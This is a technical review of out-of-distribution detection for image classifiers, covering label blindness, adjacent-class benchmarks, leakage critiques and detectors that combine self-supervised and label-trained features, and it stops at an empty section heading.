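The benchmark started from the 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that a recent relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, using a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, and examples of the ImageNet classes most likely to cause confusion. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the three had to reach a consensus. The final benchmark contains 655 images from 522 classes outside ImageNet-1K. One of them, labelled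 as an electric ray in ImageNet, shows a freshwater fish called a Denison barb. Of the remaining images, 962 contained an ImageNet object and 980 were too ambiguous to use.

EVA02-L, a large transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, wrongly accepted 65.0% of these images even with the best of 21 scores, using thresholds that accept 95% of ID images. Its best result on NINCO was 16.9%. The lack of collection clues is only one likely reason for the difference. Human annotators had mistaken every image for a known class, and more than half of the images show a close relative of that class. The training set went through a similar labelling process, so it probably contains similar errors, and a detector fitted to it may have learned to classify some Denison barbs as electric rays.

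The paper's abstract states that no combination of classifier and detector has an FPR@95 below 51%, but the best result in its main table is 64.4%. The 64.4% is the best result for the eight models with a head trained on ImageNet labels. It comes from DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion parameters, combined with a relative Mahalanobis score on normalized features. The 51% comes from SigLIP2-g, a model trained to match images with text, without training on ImageNet labels.

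SigLIP2-g detects OOD images by comparing each image with two lists of names. One contains the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other contains things outside them, known as negative labels. If $a(x,t)$ is a measure of how well image $x$ matches name $t$, the score is the share of the total that goes to the ImageNet names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

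Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and obtained about 19,600 negative labels. These gave an FPR@95 of 51.3%, and adding general words from a dictionary database lowered it to 51.2%. Supplying the correct names of the 522 OOD classes instead lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features can evidently separate most of the images, but nobody would have the correct names in advance.

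The 64.4% result doesn't show that detection works without labels either, because Rozumnyi and colleagues used the ImageNet labels to train a linear probe, a single classification layer on top of the frozen DINOv3 encoder's features. The Mahalanobis score also uses those labels, but nearest-neighbour distance does not, and the next table includes its results for the two frozen models. All figures are the share of OOD images accepted.

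| Model | Training | Best of 21 scores | Nearest neighbour | Best scores on 14 other OOD datasets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 80.2% | 91.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 69.0% | 83.5% | 29.5% |
| EVA02-L | Masked modelling, then labels | 65.0% | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| DINOv2-g | No labels, frozen | 68.7% | 76.0% | 30.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | No labels, frozen | 64.4% | 84.0% | 27.8% |

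With 655 images, chance alone can shift a figure by up to four points, so DINOv3's small lead over EVA02-L could be due to chance. EVA02-L is also about 20 times smaller. Without labels, DINOv3's error rate rose to 84.0% and DINOv2's to 76.0%, the latter about the same as EVA02-L's with the same scoring method. Comparing each image with the class means instead of its nearest neighbours lowered DINOv3's error rate to 67.5%. This suggests that its features contain useful information about the classes, but that a detector needs labels to use it well.

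The choice of Mahalanobis score mattered far more for DINOv3 than for DINOv2. With DINOv3, the plain score accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, close to what guessing would produce, while the normalized relative version accepted 64.4%. With DINOv2, the two versions accepted 69.9% and 69.5%. Testing only the plain score would have made DINOv3's features look much worse than DINOv2's.

EVA02-L does not fit a simple rule that fine-tuning harms detection. Its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K after self-supervised training, yet it had the lowest average error on the other 14 datasets. This fine-tuning covered far more classes than that of Yang and colleagues, who used datasets with 6 to 101 classes and held out a third of the classes. It may also have included many of the classes that the benchmarks count as unseen.

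Two of those benchmarks show how much earlier exposure to the classes could matter. On ImageNet-OOD, the five models trained on ImageNet-21K labels accepted between 18.8% and 36.5% of the images, while the two frozen models accepted 38.4% and 40.7%. On Places, a separately assembled collection of scenes, DINOv3 accepted 17.8%, the lowest rate of all eight models, while EVA02-L accepted 25.3% and DINOv2 27.1%. The models differ in other ways, so these results don't prove that earlier exposure caused the reversal. To find out, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images with and without labels, after removing every class that later serves as OOD.

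## Why features learned without labels can miss new classes

The frozen DINOv2 model that Yang and colleagues tested recognized other visual domains almost perfectly but did poorly on unseen classes from the same domain. Three members of that team, Hong Yang, Qi Yu and Travis Desell, had already described a possible explanation, label blindness, in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025). Label blindness occurs when features learned without labels don't carry the information that defines the classes.

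Their example is a detector for unfamiliar facial expressions. Suppose a developer trains SimCLR on unlabelled photographs of happy, sad and angry faces. If nearly every photograph shows a different person, the network can match two views of the same photograph by face shape, hair and lighting. The views usually share an expression too, but the network can match them without encoding it. The features of a frightened face may then closely resemble those of training faces with similar hair and lighting, so a distance score will rate it as ordinary. The network would be more likely to encode expression if many of the negatives showed the same person with a different expression, so the outcome depends on the photographs as well as the training task.

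Yang, Yu and Desell illustrate this with heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a SimCLR network's features. The eyebrows and mouth, which matter most for expression, do not stand out. A few heatmaps are weak evidence, but Shu, Gu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Facial Expression Recognition*. They found that when a network learns to tell individual photographs apart, identity and face styling interfere with recognising expression. They improved recognition by changing the training to favour expression, which they could do because they knew in advance that expression was what mattered.

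### The theorem

The formal version treats an image $x$ as two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which could be identity and expression. The training task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. The encoder produces a representation $z$ that is sufficient for the task and minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1)$$

The first term penalizes the encoder for storing information about the image, the second rewards it for storing information that helps with the task, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. By the theorem, $I(x_2;z)=0$ under these conditions, so the representation contains no information about expression.

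A short version of the proof starts by splitting the stored information into a part that helps with the task and a superfluous part:

$$I(x;z) = I(z;y_1) + I(x;z|y_1)$$

Every sufficient representation has the same amount of the first part, so the loss is lowest when the superfluous part is zero. Then $z$ contains no information about the image beyond what $y_1$ provides. Since $y_1$ contains no information about $x_2$, $z$ contains none either.

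In a simple example, two independent bits describe each photograph. The first records whether it shows Ann or Ben, and the second whether the person is smiling or frowning. All four combinations are equally common, and the task is to identify the person.

| What $z$ stores | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y_1)$ | Loss with $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and expression | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Identity | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
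| Expression | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The loss is lowest when the representation stores only identity. Photographs of Ann smiling and frowning then have the same representation, so every detection score gives them the same value, and the AUROC for frowns is 0.5.

Yang, Yu and Desell add a lemma showing that training only on ID data does not help, even though those data contain a restricted set of expressions. If identity and expression are independent, keeping only the smiling photographs leaves the mix of identities unchanged, so the selection gives the network no clue about expression. They conclude from the theorem and the lemma that training on the selected photographs must still produce a representation with no information about expression, and that failure is guaranteed.

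The lemma is sound, but it doesn't fully support this last conclusion, because the loss on ID photographs constrains the encoder only on those photographs. An encoder trained on smiling faces could output 0 for Ann smiling, 1 for Ben smiling and 2 for any frown. On the training data, its outputs and loss would match those of the encoder that stores identity alone, but it would detect every frown. Training neither encourages nor prevents this third output. The mathematics therefore supports only the weaker claim that a network whose task does not depend on expression can detect new expressions only by luck or through some side effect of training.

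Real tasks and labels are rarely fully independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to cases where the representation holds a little information about the label. If a classifier predicts one of $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels from $z$ and makes errors with probability $P_e$, then

$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|\mathcal{Y}|-1) \;\ge\; H(y) - I(z;y)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Seven equally common expressions have an entropy of 2.81 bits. If $z$ holds no information about them, any classifier must be wrong at least 86% of the time, the same as guessing. With a tenth of a bit the minimum falls to about 71%, and with one bit to about 34%.

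These are the error rates of the best possible classifier, and a real one may do much worse. The inequality applies to naming the expression, while a detector only has to recognize that the expression is new. It shows that too little information makes errors unavoidable, but it doesn't rule out a useful detector that has only slight information.

The argument builds on an earlier result called no free generalization. As Yang, Yu and Desell restate it, whenever one representation of an image holds less information than another, some label can be predicted only from the fuller one. In the example of Ann and Ben, that label is the expression. The earlier theorem doesn't identify the lost label, which might be unimportant, such as whether a particular pixel is slightly brighter than its neighbour. The newer theorem specifies a set of labels at risk, those independent of the training task.

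Both results apply to any encoder that discards information, including one trained on labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that label-trained encoders can likewise miss changes of visual domain.

### The adjacent OOD benchmark

Label blindness is easy to overlook when the OOD images come from a different dataset, so Yang, Yu and Desell built their benchmark from adjacent OOD inputs, which are held-out classes of the ID dataset.

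They argue that almost any deployed system could encounter such inputs. A finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class. If 1% of patients have a skin condition, a random sample of 300 patients will omit it about 5% of the time. Real samples are usually more likely to miss classes than random ones, and no dataset of diseases assembled today can include a disease that appears next year. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a medical benchmark in which 26 skin conditions are the known classes and 199 others are outliers.

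The benchmark uses three datasets. The first contains about 36,000 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions. The second contains 16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes, each a particular make, model and year. The third contains 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food. For each dataset, Yang, Yu and Desell randomly chose 25% of the classes as OOD and trained on the rest. They repeated this with three random seeds so the results would not depend on a single choice of classes.

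The researchers trained ResNet-50s on 64-by-64-pixel images using labels, SimCLR or rotation prediction. They trained the supervised network for 160 epochs and scored its outputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP). They trained the self-supervised networks for 510 epochs and scored their features by either nearest-neighbour distance or SSD's Mahalanobis score. They also tested the diffusion model that fills in a checkerboard, and CLIPN, a version of CLIP that its developers trained to recognize when a description does not fit an image.

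| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, better of two scores | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, worst of three scores | 0.442 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

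The figures are AUROCs. On faces and cars, the detectors trained without labels or captions did little better than chance. SimCLR's results on faces varied by more than four points between seeds, so even its 0.550 may not be a real improvement on chance. SimCLR clearly beat chance only on food.

The same method, SimCLR with nearest-neighbour distance, detected images from other collections very well. With faces as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was 0.997. With cars as ID it was 0.981, and with food 0.998. The features clearly contained a lot of information about the images, but not in a form that helped these scores distinguish new facial expressions or car models from known ones.

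CLIPN did better than the supervised network on cars and food but worse on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to the captions in its training data. Many of the training images look much like those in the benchmark and have captions that name the make and model of a car, or a dish such as Caesar salad. Images with the word "angry" in their captions often contain no human face, and one shows a clenched fist. If they are right, the captions served as labels for cars and food but not for facial expressions. The explanation fits the results, but it is based on a handful of example images. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the captions that name cars and see whether its advantage on cars disappears.

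### When labels help

The benchmark compares one fixed set of detectors, so it says little about how the value of labels changes with the type of OOD input. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, studied this question by treating the ID data as a graph. Each point in the graph is an augmented image, such as a crop or a recoloured copy. The strength of the link between two points $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that augmentation would produce both from the same original photograph $\bar{x}$:

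$$\zeta_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\big[\,T(x|\bar{x})\,T(x'|\bar{x})\,\big]$$

Here $T(x|\bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns $\bar{x}$ into $x$. Labels add links between all images of the same class. Du and colleagues then compute features from the main patterns of connection in the graph and show that a network would learn equivalent features by minimizing a particular contrastive loss. They place each OOD image among the ID images based on its similarity to them.

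Their example uses three cat breeds. The Ragdoll and the Sphynx are the ID classes, and the Scottish Fold is OOD. Without labels, photographs of all three breeds may have many links to one another, so their features overlap. Training with labels groups each known breed tightly, which leaves the Scottish Fold outside both groups. If the OOD images show dogs instead, features learned without labels may already separate them from the cats, so adding labels helps little.

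To measure the benefit, Du and colleagues use an oracle probe. Let $G$ be the probe's error without ID labels minus its error with them. In simplified form, and under several assumptions, their theorem gives the lower bound

$$G \ge \frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\Big[1+\lVert \tilde{A}_{OI}\rVert^2\big(2N^2-\lVert \tilde{A}\rVert^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of ID points and $M$ the number of OOD points. $\tilde{A}_{OI}$ holds the links between OOD and ID points, $\tilde{A}$ the links among ID points before labels are added, and $q$ the links between each ID point and the labelled classes. $C$ is a positive constant, and $\phi_l$ is the weight of the links that labels add. The bound grows when OOD images resemble ID images more closely, the unlabelled ID data have fewer links among themselves, and ID images have stronger links to the labelled classes.

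The expression in brackets is always positive, so labels never hurt under these assumptions. However, Sehwag and colleagues found that SSD far outperformed the Mahalanobis score of a label-trained network on several datasets. Both findings can be correct, because a probe trained on OOD examples can use information that the Mahalanobis score does not.

Du and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, with and without its labels. In one version, they trained the probe on part of the OOD dataset used for testing. In the other, they trained it on 300,000 random photographs, so it had to generalize to the test dataset.

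| OOD data | Matching probe, no labels | Matching probe, labels | General probe, no labels | General probe, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.554 | 0.677 |
| House numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.830 |
| Textures | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.709 | 0.752 |
| Places | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.850 |

As predicted, labels helped most with CIFAR-10, whose images are most similar to those in CIFAR-100. With the general probe, labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by an average of 5.3 points on the five far-OOD datasets. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the adjacent OOD benchmark because the probe and the architecture are the same with and without labels.

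The first column also complicates the idea of label blindness. Features learned without labels separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.859, when the probe had examples of CIFAR-10. With the general probe, the AUROC on the same features fell to 0.554. The features contained much of the relevant information, but the general probe had no CIFAR-10 examples with which to locate it.

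### How well the results fit the theory

For faces, too, an AUROC of 0.520 could mean that SimCLR's features contain almost no information about expression, which Yang, Yu and Desell consider likely. The features could also contain some of this information, but with identity and lighting affecting the detector's distance measurements much more. An oracle probe on the same networks would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

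Related work at least partly supports the second explanation. In *Pose-disentangled Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Facial Representation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained networks without labels on faces from videos of about 7,000 speakers, also at 64 by 64 pixels, then fitted a linear classifier to the features to recognize expressions. With SimCLR features, the classifier was right about 50% of the time on the same collection of faces that the adjacent OOD benchmark uses. Fully supervised networks reached 68% to 70%, and guessing among seven equally common expressions would be right 14% of the time. The SimCLR features had therefore lost some information about expression but kept a useful amount. The benchmark's networks were trained on different data, so they may have kept more or less.

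The choice of training task also affects which features a network learns. Ordinary contrastive training treats a flipped or rotated face as a match for the original, so the network learns to ignore pose. Liu and colleagues added a second branch that treats these copies as negatives, much as CSI does with rotated photographs, and found that the resulting features were better for recognizing expressions.

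CIFAR provides a milder test of the theory, because its classes differ more in overall appearance. When Yang, Yu and Desell held out a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classes, SimCLR had an AUROC of 0.776 with either nearest-neighbour distance or the Mahalanobis score, compared with 0.853 for the supervised network. With the Mahalanobis score, SimCLR had a slightly lower FPR@95 than the supervised network, at 69.1% against 73.0%, although the results varied considerably between seeds. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR had an AUROC of 0.688 with nearest-neighbour distance and 0.702 with the Mahalanobis score, against 0.783 for the supervised network. A network that can tell a photograph of an airplane from other photographs has to encode much of what separates airplanes from dogs. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts failure only when the task and the labels have little in common.

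That flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Nobody measured the mutual information between SimCLR's task and the labels in any of these datasets. The researchers inferred that it was low for faces and cars because detection failed there, and higher for CIFAR because detection worked. A stronger test would estimate the mutual information first and then predict which datasets detection would fail on.

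The experimental setup may also have made self-supervision look worse than it could. Removing the held-out classes left only about 6,100 car photographs for training, which is very few for a network trained from scratch. At 64 by 64 pixels, the differences between two model years may occupy only a few pixels. SimCLR's augmentations included random rotation, which made detection worse in Tack and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The two studies may have used rotations of different sizes, so the effect here could be smaller.

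The supervised baseline was also weak, with an FPR@95 between 81% and 89% on the three main datasets. Labels raised performance above near chance, but not enough to make the detector a useful safeguard. The supervised network used a different score from the SimCLR networks, so part of the gap may come from the scores. Applying nearest-neighbour distance to the supervised features would have shown how much.

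However, a shortage of training images cannot fully explain why features learned without labels have trouble with new classes. Yang and colleagues tested a frozen DINOv2, which had learned from far more images, and its fine-tuned version still did better on unseen classes.

### Whether held-out classes make a fair test

Researchers had been holding out classes in this way for some time when Yang, Yu and Desell presented adjacent OOD detection as a new task. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) splits a collection of aircraft photographs into 90 known and 10 unknown classes in several different ways. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes the method as common for datasets of birds, aircraft and cars, including the car dataset that the adjacent OOD benchmark uses. Yang, Yu and Desell's more original step was to use random splits to test whether detectors trained without labels had learned anything about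 the classes.

Such splits mostly avoid the covariate shift that, as Rozumnyi and colleagues point out, even carefully checked benchmarks such as NINCO may introduce.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Test* that these splits also have a serious weakness. When the held-out class overlaps the known classes in feature space, its images may look more typical than many ID images. An anomaly score can then perform below chance on one held-out class and well above chance on another.

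The same score can rank OOD inputs above ID inputs when one class is held out and below them when another is. Suppose three classes have a single feature, with averages of −3, 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector measures distance from the overall ID mean. If the class at 3 is held out, the ID mean is −1.5 and the AUROC is about 0.98. If the class at 0 is held out, the ID mean is 0, which is also the average of the OOD inputs, and the AUROC is about 0.03. Reversing the score would fix the second case but ruin the first, and a developer who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect cannot know which version to use.

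In this example, the classes overlap only slightly, so a nearest-neighbour score would largely solve the problem. Ascárate and colleagues are concerned with heavier overlap, where a better score may not help. To measure it, they find each image's $k$ nearest neighbours and count the share that belong to a different class:

$$\text{leakage of an image}=\frac{\text{number of neighbours from other classes}}{k}$$

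If seven of an image's ten nearest neighbours belong to other classes, the image's leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage index is the average leakage over all images. With ten equally common classes, the index would be about 0.9 if the classes were completely mixed in feature space.

They held out each class in turn from three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). They used either raw pixels or the features of a variational autoencoder (VAE). The table shows results averaged over three anomaly scores, and its last column gives the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5.

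| Dataset | Features | Leakage index | Below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | VAE | 0.84 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the held-out class scored as more normal than the in-distribution data about half the time. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that researchers should report leakage for this kind of benchmark before using its AUROCs as evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

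Raw pixels and simple autoencoders are poor at grouping photographs by content, however, so much of this overlap may reflect the features rather than the benchmark. Balachandran computed a version of the same index on features from networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and obtained averages of about 0.09. In the benchmarks with deliberately leaked classes, the index could not identify those classes, with an AUROC of 0.52, whereas Balachandran's own test reached 0.995. The leaked classes in these tests formed separate clusters, so examining their neighbours did not reveal the leak. Ascárate and colleagues designed their index to detect overlap, so these results do not refute their work, but a low index does not rule out every flaw in a benchmark.

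Because reversals are possible, an average AUROC near 0.5 in the adjacent OOD results could mean that a detector has no useful signal for any class, or that it ranks some held-out classes too high and others too low. On cars, where each split holds out 49 classes at once, these reversals could cancel out in the average. Results for individual classes would show whether this happened.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what a low score means. Yang, Yu and Desell hold that the benchmark is meant to create heavy overlap between known and unknown classes, and that a detector that fails there has features unsuited to the labels. Ascárate and colleagues hold that heavy overlap stops the benchmark from measuring a consistent idea of abnormality. Both views have merit, because training without labels gives a detector no information about which differences count. If its training photographs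 show a particular group of people smiling, a frown on a familiar face and a smile on an unfamiliar one are both new. The benchmark treats only the frown as OOD, based on labels that were not used to train the detector. A low score is therefore good evidence that a detector is unsuitable for a given set of classes, but weak evidence that it cannot recognize unfamiliar inputs in general.

Yang, Yu and Desell accept that labels are unnecessary in some applications. If a hospital only wants to know whether a patient has any disease, it may not matter that the detector treats a new disease as a familiar one. The risk is also low when the set of possible classes is complete, as with aircraft from the Second World War. For other applications, they recommend methods that add a small amount of labelled data to self-supervised training, but they do not say how many labels a detector would need.

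## Detectors that use both kinds of features

On single-domain datasets, frozen self-supervised models are best at detecting images from other domains, and label-trained classifiers are best at detecting unseen classes. Researchers have tried three ways of combining the two. Domain filtering runs both models on incoming images. Teacher-guided training uses the self-supervised model only while the classifier is being trained. Pseudo-labelling groups images by their self-supervised features and trains a classifier on the groups.

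### Domain filtering

*Domain Feature Collapse* proposes a detector with two stages, each working on different features. A developer prepares it as follows:

1. Pass every training image through a frozen DINOv2 model and store its features.
2. Measure the distance from each training image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among the stored features, and choose the threshold $t_d$ that 99% of the training images pass.
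3. Set up an ordinary label-space detector, with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, on the trained classifier.

The combined detector flags a new image $x$ if

$$d_{50}(x) > t_d \quad\text{or}\quad s(x) > \tau$$

where $d_{50}(x)$ is the image's distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour in DINOv2's features.

For a dataset of colon tissue, $t_d$ was about 0.47. Suppose a colon classifier with this threshold receives a satellite photograph (distance 1.30), a slide of liver tissue (0.40) and an ordinary slide of colon muscle (0.31). The filter rejects the satellite photograph. The liver slide passes to the second detector because its DINOv2 features are similar to those of the colon slides. If the classifier's features for the liver slide lie far from those of every known tissue, the second detector flags it. If they coincide with those of muscle, the system labels the liver as muscle. The colon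 muscle slide passes both tests and receives its label.

A muscle slide from an unfamiliar scanner is harder to classify as ID or OOD. The design assumes that every ID image comes from the training domain, so a filter that responds strongly to the scanner would reject the slide, even though the classifier might have labelled it correctly.

A simpler combination would average the two detectors' scores. The researchers did not test this, but they argue that averaging would weaken each detector's strong results, whereas a filter uses DINOv2 only for the cases it handles well.

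They tested the filter on eleven single-domain datasets, including satellite images, butterflies, playing cards and diseased leaves. The table gives averages over ten of them, excluding the rock dataset. FPR@95 here is the share of ID images flagged.

| Classifier | Second detector | In-domain, no filter | In-domain, filter | Out-of-domain, no filter | Out-of-domain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
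| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 65.2% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | ReAct | 64.2% | 64.3% | 36.4% | 3.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 62.1% | 18.5% | 2.9% |

The filter nearly eliminated out-of-domain errors in five of the six cases and usually had little effect on in-domain detection. It helped even when both domains were medical. With colon tissue as ID and chest X-rays as OOD, it lowered ReAct's error from 41.0% to 0.4%. These results are averages, however, and in-domain detection got worse on some datasets. With nearest-neighbour distance on the fine-tuned DINOv2, the filter raised the in-domain error from 77.6% to 87.5% on butterflies and from 69.7% to 82.6% on playing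 cards.

With ResNet-50, the filtered detector's out-of-domain error on photographs of food was 39.1% with the Mahalanobis score but only 2.3% with nearest-neighbour distance. A strict two-stage rule should give nearly equal errors, because the same filter should reject the same images in both cases. The error of 0.2% on colon tissue is also lower than expected, since a filter that rejects 1% of ID images should produce an error of about 1%. The evaluation probably merged the two stages into a single ranking, in which case the published figures only approximate the results of a yes-or-no filter. The researchers also tuned the detectors' settings on validation images from TinyImageNet, one of the out-of-domain test sets.

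The filter worked poorly on the rock dataset. With nearest-neighbour distance on ResNet-50, it lowered the out-of-domain error only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Frozen DINOv2 alone had an error of 6.6%, so its features could separate the images and the problem was the threshold. The dataset mixes close-ups of minerals with wider scenes, and its marble class includes a kitchen countertop. Such outliers raised $t_d$ to about 1.78, which let many OOD images through. A threshold that 98% of the training images pass reduced the error to 27.9%. Including the rock dataset in the ten-dataset average would raise the filtered error from 2.5% to about 7%.

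A developer can add a domain filter to an existing classifier without retraining it, but the system must then run a second network on every image and search a store of training features. For the food dataset, that store would hold about 50,000 vectors of 384 numbers, or about 77 megabytes. False alarms from the two detectors also add up. If the filter passes 99% of ID images and the second detector passes 95% of those, the system flags about 6% of ID images.

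### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues avoid the second network by transferring some of the information in DINOv2's features to the classifier during training. The frozen DINOv2 is the teacher and the classifier is the student. The labels already train the student to separate the classes, so the method removes the class directions from the teacher's features and trains the student to predict the rest.

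Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's features for image $x$, $\mu_c$ their mean for class $c$, and $\mu$ their mean over all training images. The centred class means form the columns of a matrix $U$, which gives a projection onto the class directions:

$$U=[\mu_1-\mu,\dots,\mu_C-\mu],\qquad P_{\text{cls}}=U(U^\top U+\epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the matrix invertible. The student's target is what remains after the projection:

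$$u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x)-\mu)$$

A small additional network $h$, attached to the student, predicts this target from the student's features $z$. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for pointing in the wrong direction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos\big(h(z),u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big]$$

Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in their main experiments.

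Suppose the teacher has only two features, tissue type and tint. The mean for muscle is (2, 0), the mean for fat is (−2, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0). A muscle slide with a strong tint has the features (2.5, 1.5). Both class means lie along the first feature, so the projection removes it and leaves (0, 1.5). If $h$ predicts (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with (0, 1.5) is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. The student can reduce the penalty only by keeping information about tint, which it could discard if it were trained on labels alone.

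Subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all the training images share, so the target does not identify the domain itself. The student learns how images vary within the domain. The hope is that images from elsewhere will produce unusual values on the same features.

The next table gives FPR@95 for four of the eight scores that Yang and colleagues tested, averaged over eight datasets.

| Classifier | Score | Out-of-domain, plain | Out-of-domain, guided | In-domain, plain | In-domain, guided |
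|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ResNet-50 | ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 22.30% | 21.46% | 68.30% | 64.17% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | ViM | 22.60% | 22.21% | 64.10% | 59.07% |
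| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 31.87% | 29.99% | 66.94% | 65.99% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | MSP | 52.47% | 44.41% | 73.00% | 66.20% |

Guidance improved every average in the table, but the Mahalanobis gains for ResNet-50 may be overstated. Averaging the appendix's results for the eight datasets gives a drop from 22.5% to 15.6% out-of-domain and from 68.4% to 63.2% in-domain, roughly half the improvements shown in the table. The same check for nearest-neighbour distance matches the table.

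For the fine-tuned DINOv2, guidance barely changed the out-of-domain results of the distance scores, although it lowered MSP's error by eight points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had little to learn from a teacher with the same architecture and starting weights, but this does not fully explain the result. The student began with features that recognized other domains almost perfectly, and ordinary fine-tuning damaged them. Effective guidance should have preserved much of that ability, even if the teacher had nothing new to teach.

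Some individual results got worse. With ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis score, the out-of-domain error rose from 14.5% to 17.9% on waste and from 30.2% to 31.7% on yoga poses, while the in-domain error on kidney tissue rose from 91.3% to 93.5%. Scores based on the classifier's outputs worsened the most. On clothing, the out-of-domain error rose to 53.7% for both the energy score, from 15.8%, and MSP, from 19.7%. Yang and colleagues think that spreading the features over more directions weakened a separation in confidence that had already worked well. Classification accuracy improved on five datasets, with the largest gain, 7.7 points, on rocks, but fell by 4.1 points on yoga.

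The evidence for how guidance works is also mixed. Yang and colleagues measure the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, and report that detection improves in proportion to the increase in rank. Their chart of this relation shows five of the eight datasets and leaves out Yoga, where guidance increased the rank from 4.5 to 47.0 but the Mahalanobis score's out-of-domain error rose slightly.

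The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the score. On satellite images, increasing it from 1 to 1.5 cut ReAct's out-of-domain error from 28.7% to 14.8% but raised the energy score's error from 10.3% to 23.1%. A developer without OOD data would have no direct way to choose $\lambda$.

After training, the developer discards the teacher and the additional network, so the deployed system needs no more computation than the original classifier. Training takes more computation because DINOv2 must process every training image, and adding the method to a deployed classifier requires retraining it.

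Both methods have results for the same eight datasets, which allows a rough comparison using ResNet-50 and nearest-neighbour distance:

| Design | Networks needed in use | Retraining | Out-of-domain FPR@95 | In-domain FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1 | No | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Domain filter | 2 | No | 9.0% | 71.2% |
| Teacher-guided | 1 | Yes | 22.7% | 68.4% |

The filter's average includes rocks, where teacher guidance did better (40.4% against 52.5%). Elsewhere, the filter usually did much better on out-of-domain images. A system that can run a second network therefore gains more from keeping DINOv2 than from distilling it.

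### Supervised contrastive training as a repair

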